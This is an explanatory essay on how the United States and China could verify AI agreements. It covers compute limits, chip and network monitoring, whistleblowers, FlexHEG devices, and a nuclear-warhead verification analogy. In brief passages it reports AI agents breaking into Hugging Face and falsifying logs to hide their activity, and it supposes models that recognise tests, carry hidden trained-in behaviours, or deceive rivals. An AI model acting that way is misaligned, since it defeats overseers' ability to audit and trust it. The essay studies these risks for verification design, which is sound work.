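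## What the United States and China could check about each other's AI

Anthropic and OpenAI can give the same evaluator access, and a court can punish either of them for fraud. The United States and China have no authority above them, and each would suspect inspectors the other trusted. Each also fears what the other's AI could do in a war, so misplaced trust could do far more harm than a lost market lead.

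### What the two governments have agreed

When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses President Donald Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence". Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue and held a first round that month, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Wallstreetcn's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*.

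The two sides agreed to meet again by the end of November, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives the date as the 27th. The outcome of that meeting is still unclear. In a Chinese preview, Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the expected topics were what counts as a serious risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what should happen if one side fails to report. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

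Trump and Xi also met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general. It says Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Trump then announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when they would apply.

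The two governments have not announced any verification. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military understanding.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Even a channel that works well would carry only each government's claims. Suppose American AI agents break into a Chinese power company during a test, and Washington calls to say it was an accident. The call wouldn't prove that to Beijing, because Washington would say the same after a deliberate attack.

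Washington could back up its claim with records of what the agents were told to do. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so even an honest government might pass on false records. Records would be more convincing if the company had sent their hashes to an outside party as the agents worked, because neither the agents nor the company could then change them undetected. Even those records wouldn't show that nobody gave the agents other instructions elsewhere.

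### From an aim to a claim that someone can check

On 24 November, twelve researchers from China, the United States and Europe published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines how to turn the aims of AI governance into concrete claims that the two countries could check. Xi's call for AI to remain under human control is hard to turn into such a claim, because an inspector can't visit a data centre and check for human control. The two governments would have to narrow the aim in several steps, such as these.

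1. The aim is that AI remains under human control.
2. The rule is that nobody may use more than 10²⁷ operations (additions and multiplications) to train a model unless both governments have agreed to it.
3. The claim is that between March and June, the chips at a certain site ran only the jobs on a certain list, and no job broke the rule.

If the third statement is false, an inspector can discover that. But it is much weaker than the first statement, because a model trained within the limit might still escape control, and one trained beyond the limit might be harmless.

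Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary ways to check such claims, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The earlier cases roughly illustrate them. An evaluator with an employee's access provides oversight, a zero-knowledge proof establishes a mathematical statement about a computation, and chip certificates depend on the infrastructure. To check the claim about the site, inspectors could interview its engineers, the operator could prove parts of the calculation, or devices could record what the chips did.

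The paper also considers how the two countries could develop these tools so that both trust them. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) point to a Cold War precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests. In 1988 each side measured the force of a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, which let both see how well the instruments worked before relying on them. An equivalent for AI might be a joint trial in which each country hides a forbidden training run among permitted ones and the other tries to find it. The trial would cost little, and the models could be small and worthless.

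### A limit on training runs, checked in six ways

The most detailed plan for checking rules of this kind is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper based on existing research and 18 expert interviews. The plan covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and it has six largely independent layers of verification. A full version of any layer could in principle check compliance alone, so the others would be backups.

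The layers would have to detect training runs that exceed the limit of 10²⁷ operations. If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a run uses 40% of that capacity, reaching the limit takes about 29 million chip-days, for instance 290,000 chips working for 100 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a site with that many chips needs about 400 megawatts, enough for more than 300,000 American homes.

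The size of the hardware is a major reason to check computing power instead of software. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, because advanced AI depends on it and states can control the design and movement of the physical hardware it requires.

**Features inside the chip.** A chip with the right security features runs only approved software and signs a record of its work. Adding up the records would reveal a run that exceeded the limit. A developer could try to split one run into ten and declare each as a separate model, so the records must also show which weights each job started from. Chantasantitam and colleagues built certificates that link models in this way. Of the six layers, this one gives the clearest view of what a chip is doing, and some of its features are already common in commercial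 chips. The main danger is that the manufacturer has built in a way to falsify the record. One check would be to compare a scan of the chip's circuits with its published design, but Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. States might also have to replace chips that lack secure features.

Separate network devices that both countries have examined could intercept the data that chips exchange. Training a large model requires huge numbers of chips to share updates constantly, whereas a model that answers customers can run on small groups of chips with little traffic between groups. If an operator declares that 50,000 chips are answering customers but the traffic connects them all, the traffic doesn't match the declaration. However, an operator could disguise training traffic as another kind of work, and no one yet has a dependable way to show from the traffic that a cluster ran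 only the declared job.

**Power meters and other sensors.** The verifier could measure a site's electricity use, estimate how much computing it did, and compare that with the declared jobs. It would also repeat parts of those jobs to confirm that they are real. An operator could cheat by overstating how much chip time the declared jobs need. For example, a site with 290,000 chips could declare that a training job uses 30% of each chip's capacity when it really uses 40%. The job would then take only three quarters of the declared time, which would free the equivalent of 72,500 chips, enough to complete a secret run of 10²⁷ operations in about 13 months. To rule this out, the verifier needs to know how efficient each job could have been, and how to determine that is another open research problem.

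**Whistleblowers.** A secret run needs people, and one of them might report it. If 200 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If the state instead uses 50 carefully chosen people who each have a 0.1% chance, the overall chance falls to 5%. Governments could set up a reporting programme quickly, but they would need to protect whistleblowers from a state trying to silence them.

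**Interviews.** Inspectors can ask employees separately what a group of chips was doing and look for contradictions. Interviews also need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against people trained to lie. Baker and colleagues say better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

**National intelligence.** Spies, intercepted messages and hacked computers could reveal a violation that inspectors weren't allowed to see. States already gather intelligence in these ways and need no agreement to do so. But a government that accuses its rival may have to reveal its source, and other countries can't easily tell whether the accusation is true.

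The three layers that depend on people could therefore provide some assurance fairly soon. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress, because many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them.

If each layer independently caught half of all violations, the six together would catch 98%. But a real violation would probably evade several layers at once. A power meter in a declared data centre can't measure a secret one, and a small, loyal staff would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

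Whether the limit works may thus depend on finding undeclared chips. One option is to count chips as they leave the factory and track where they go. If a country makes a million a year and 50,000 escape the count, those 50,000 would need about 19 months to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations. The other side would have some time to notice, and a secret site of that size would draw about 70 megawatts, which might make it detectable in satellite images. But counting would require access to chip factories in both countries. Bessent says China is ordering few American chips because it is building its own supply, so records of American exports will cover a shrinking share of China's chips.

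### Hardware that both countries could accept

James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple have proposed a more ambitious device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG). A secure enclosure around the AI chip detects attempts to open it, and a small additional processor inside the enclosure checks the chip's activity against agreed rules. The design would be public so that anyone could look for flaws. The rules are software, so states could change them without replacing the hardware.

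To enforce the training limit, each device could hold a permit for a set amount of work on one model. The processor would count operations, record the model's weights at the start and end, and stop the chip when the permit ran out. Such a device would prevent violations, while an evaluator inside a company can only report them.

The same feature makes it dangerous. If permits lasted 30 days and both governments had to sign each renewal, the United States could shut down China's data centres within a month by refusing to sign during a crisis over Taiwan. Permits could instead renew automatically unless both governments agreed to stop them, but a violator would never agree to stop its own chips, so the device could report violations but not stop them. Baker and colleagues advise caution about verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any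 enforcement. They group FlexHEGs with network devices, some of which operators could attach to existing chips. The strongest versions would require new hardware around the chip.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, outlines a scheme in which states would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a mutually verified data centre that can analyse secret information without revealing it. The mutually verified data centre is useful because interpreting the evidence from a power meter or network device may require the model's weights and training data, which neither country would send to the other's laboratory.

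The shared data centre could check training much as AFTUNE does, by repeating randomly chosen stretches of it. If the developer saves the state of its model 100,000 times during a run and a tenth of the stretches between saves are false, repeating 38 stretches would give a 98% chance of catching at least one false one. For a run of 10²⁷ operations, this would take 1,000 chips about 11 days. Storing the saved states would cost more than the computation, since 100,000 copies of 10 terabytes each add up to a million terabytes.

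A clever developer, however, would falsify much less than a tenth of the record. It could run a fifth of the training in secret and record it as a single stretch with a large change in the weights. Random checks would almost never find that stretch, so the inspectors should also repeat the stretches in which the weights change most.

The Oxford report and Baker and colleagues largely agree that states need to build devices in data centres and a trusted place to analyse the results. Both present research now as a way to make later agreements possible. MIRI's governance team has studied trusted execution environments for the same kind of private monitoring. Ansari is the most pessimistic and considers no current mechanism adequate against a highly capable state. This is compatible with the Oxford report and Baker and colleagues, because Ansari rates existing mechanisms while they describe what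 states could build. Ansari's rating is more relevant to a negotiator who needs an answer this year.

### Inspections that reassure too much

Country 2 in the war example kept inspectors out because they would have found its weak point. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, a 2020 paper by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, puts the same problem at the centre of a theory of arms control. It starts from the puzzle that states have rarely agreed to build fewer weapons, even though both sides should prefer such an agreement. When two states both build weapons, they often spend a great deal of money and end up in the same relative position as before.

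Their explanation is that monitoring helps a state both to see whether the other side complies and to plan an attack on it. An agreement needs enough transparency to detect cheating but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to defeat. If one side needs more monitoring to be reassured than the other can safely allow, no level is acceptable to both.

Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the arms races between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Iraq's government had reason to fear that inspectors searching for banned weapons would also learn how to find and attack its leaders.

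The 1963 treaty against nuclear testing also banned only what the superpowers could monitor from a distance. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the treaty left out underground tests, which required intrusive inspection. The superpowers continued to test underground.

AI makes the problem worse in one respect, because an inspector who copies a model's weights has the model itself, whereas an inspector who sees a missile can only describe it. The inspecting state could then use the model, look for weaknesses in it, or practise against it before a negotiation. A map of a country's data centres would also show an attacker where to strike. But AI also makes the problem easier in another respect, because audits like Schnabl and colleagues' can keep everything but the result secret. Physicists have found a way to do something similar with nuclear warheads.

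### How to check a warhead without learning its design

Suppose a country agrees to dismantle 100 warheads and brings out 100 sealed containers. The inspector wants to confirm that they contain real warheads, but measuring one closely would reveal how to build it. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a solution that compares each container's contents with a warhead already accepted as genuine, without revealing the measurements of either.

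The host fires high-energy neutrons through the object at an array of detectors behind it. Thick or dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts form an image of the inside, which no one, including the inspector, may see. To hide it, the host loads each detector before the test with a secret number of counts, equal to the count expected with nothing in the way minus the count expected behind a genuine warhead.

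Suppose a detector would record 1,000 neutrons with nothing in the way and 300 behind a genuine warhead. The host preloads it with 700. If the tested object is genuine, the detector reads 1,000 after the test, and so does every other detector, however much material was in front of it. The inspector sees a blank image and learns only that the object matches a genuine warhead.

If a fake lets 450 neutrons through, the same detector reads 1,150. The host could try to hide this by preloading the fake's detector with 550. To prevent that, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object under test. The table shows the final reading in each case.

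| | Detector preloaded with 700 | Detector preloaded with 550 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference warhead (300 pass through) | 1,000 | 850 |
| Fake (450 pass through) | 1,150 | 1,000 |

With one of the two assignments, both readings are 1,000 and the fake passes. With the other, both are wrong. The host has to prepare the detectors before it knows which assignment the inspector will choose, so the best it can do is escape half the time. If they repeat the test n times with newly prepared detectors, the chance of catching a fake is

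1 − (1/2)ⁿ.

Five rounds would catch a fake 97% of the time, and six would catch it 98.4% of the time. If the inspector initially thought the object was equally likely to be fake or genuine, six clean rounds would raise its confidence that the object was genuine to 98.5%. That is just above the confidence required in the Prisoner's Dilemma when being cheated meant losing 100.

Random variation could give away part of the secret. A count that averages 1,000 typically varies by about 32, while one that averages 300 varies by only about 17. If the host preloaded exactly 700 every time, the final reading would vary by about 17, and the inspector could work out the 300 from that. The preloads therefore have to vary randomly in the same way as neutron counts, so that the total varies by about 32 whatever is inside the container. The inspector can still detect the fake, because its reading of 1,150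 differs from 1,000 by almost five times that variation.

The reference warhead has to be genuine, or the host could show 101 identical fakes. An inspector can pick a missile at random from those on duty and use its warhead as the reference, because a country that relies on its missiles is unlikely to put fakes on them. Glaser, Goldston and two colleagues later demonstrated the comparison with metal cubes in place of warheads.

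### Why a neural network has no reference warhead

Part of this method carries over to AI. The host commits to its preparations before the inspector chooses at random what to test, and AFTUNE and the checks in a shared data centre depend on the same order. Comparing two neural networks is easier than comparing two warheads, because equal hashes show in a single round that the networks are identical, bit for bit.

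The difficulty is finding a standard to compare AI systems with. Warheads of one type share a design, so an inspector needs to confirm only that an object is of that type, without examining what it does. Inspectors of an AI system mainly need to know what it does, and no one has a model with a proven harmless objective that could serve as the standard. Even if one existed, it would be out of date within months, and each new model would differ from it in billions of numbers.

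A looser comparison wouldn't help much, since having weights close to a safe model's isn't evidence that a model is safe. A little further training can add a hidden behaviour while changing the weights only slightly. Also, two models trained in the same way from different random starting points can behave almost identically but have completely different weights.

The inspector also cannot get a trusted reference by choosing a model already in use. A warhead on an active missile is probably genuine because its owner depends on it. A model that a government uses in its own ministries probably serves that government well, but a rival may fear this because the model might be honest with its owner and plan to deceive everyone else.

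### Which promises this would be enough for

Nearly all of these methods check chips, computation or test results. The table applies them to five promises that the two governments have made or discussed, or might plausibly make.

| Promise | What the other side could examine | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| To report serious AI incidents | records of each incident | the reporting side keeps the records and may not report at all |
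| Not to train above a limit | chips, network traffic, power use, and people | hidden chips, and methods that need less computation |
| To test large models before release | the test program, and hashes of the tested and released models | the model may recognise the test |
| To have a person approve every major military action | weapons software and command procedures | the owner can change the software after the inspection |
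| To keep AI systems from acquiring dangerous objectives | weights and training data | no tool finds such objectives reliably |

The second and third promises can be verified without knowing any system's objective, because they are about what people do with computers. A state keeps its promise not to train above a limit by leaving its chips idle or using them for something else, and the other side can check this without inspecting any models. Traditional arms control was similar, since it relied on counting missiles rather than on knowing how leaders intended to use them. This kind of verification could be enough for an agreement to slow the most advanced training, or to postpone a release until certain tests are complete.

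Verification doesn't have to be perfect either, if it is quick. Suppose a complete secret run would do 100 units of damage to the other side, spread evenly over 100 days. If the other side learned of the violation only at the end, it would need to be 98% confident of compliance before agreeing to the limit. If it learned within ten days, it would lose only 10 units, and with the earlier payoffs 85% confidence would be enough. This favours power meters and network devices, which produce evidence every minute, over yearly interviews.

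Progress in AI makes the limit harder to enforce, however. If better methods let a developer train an equally dangerous model with a fifth of the computation, the two sides would have to lower the limit to 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The 50,000 hidden chips that needed 19 months for the original run could then finish the smaller one in less than four. Each such improvement reduces the computation and time needed for a violation, while the inspectors' methods stay the same. Baker and colleagues treat choosing rules that reduce the danger as a separate problem from checking compliance, and choosing the rules may be harder.

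The promise about military decisions is hard to verify for different reasons. The Oxford report predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Owners are unlikely to open these devices to a rival, and could reprogram them after the inspector left. A person's presence is also weak evidence of human control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. If an officer has ten seconds to approve each of 200 targets, the system has effectively made the decisions, but an inspector who saw the officer's signature on every order would find no violation. The two governments could more easily verify a rule about a few fixed installations, such as nuclear command centres, though these are also the sites they would least want to show each other.

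Verification is weakest when a state wants to rely on what an AI system will decide on its own. Two countries might one day let AI systems manage a ceasefire or run their early warning networks, and each would need to know how the other's system would act in a crisis that nobody had tested. Chip records could confirm that the system had received no forbidden training, and a hash could confirm that it was the one both sides had examined, but neither would show whether the system would hold fire. For the next few years, the two governments would do better to make promises about their own actions, such as how much computing power they use and which models they release, and not let AI systems make any decision that the other side must be able to trust.
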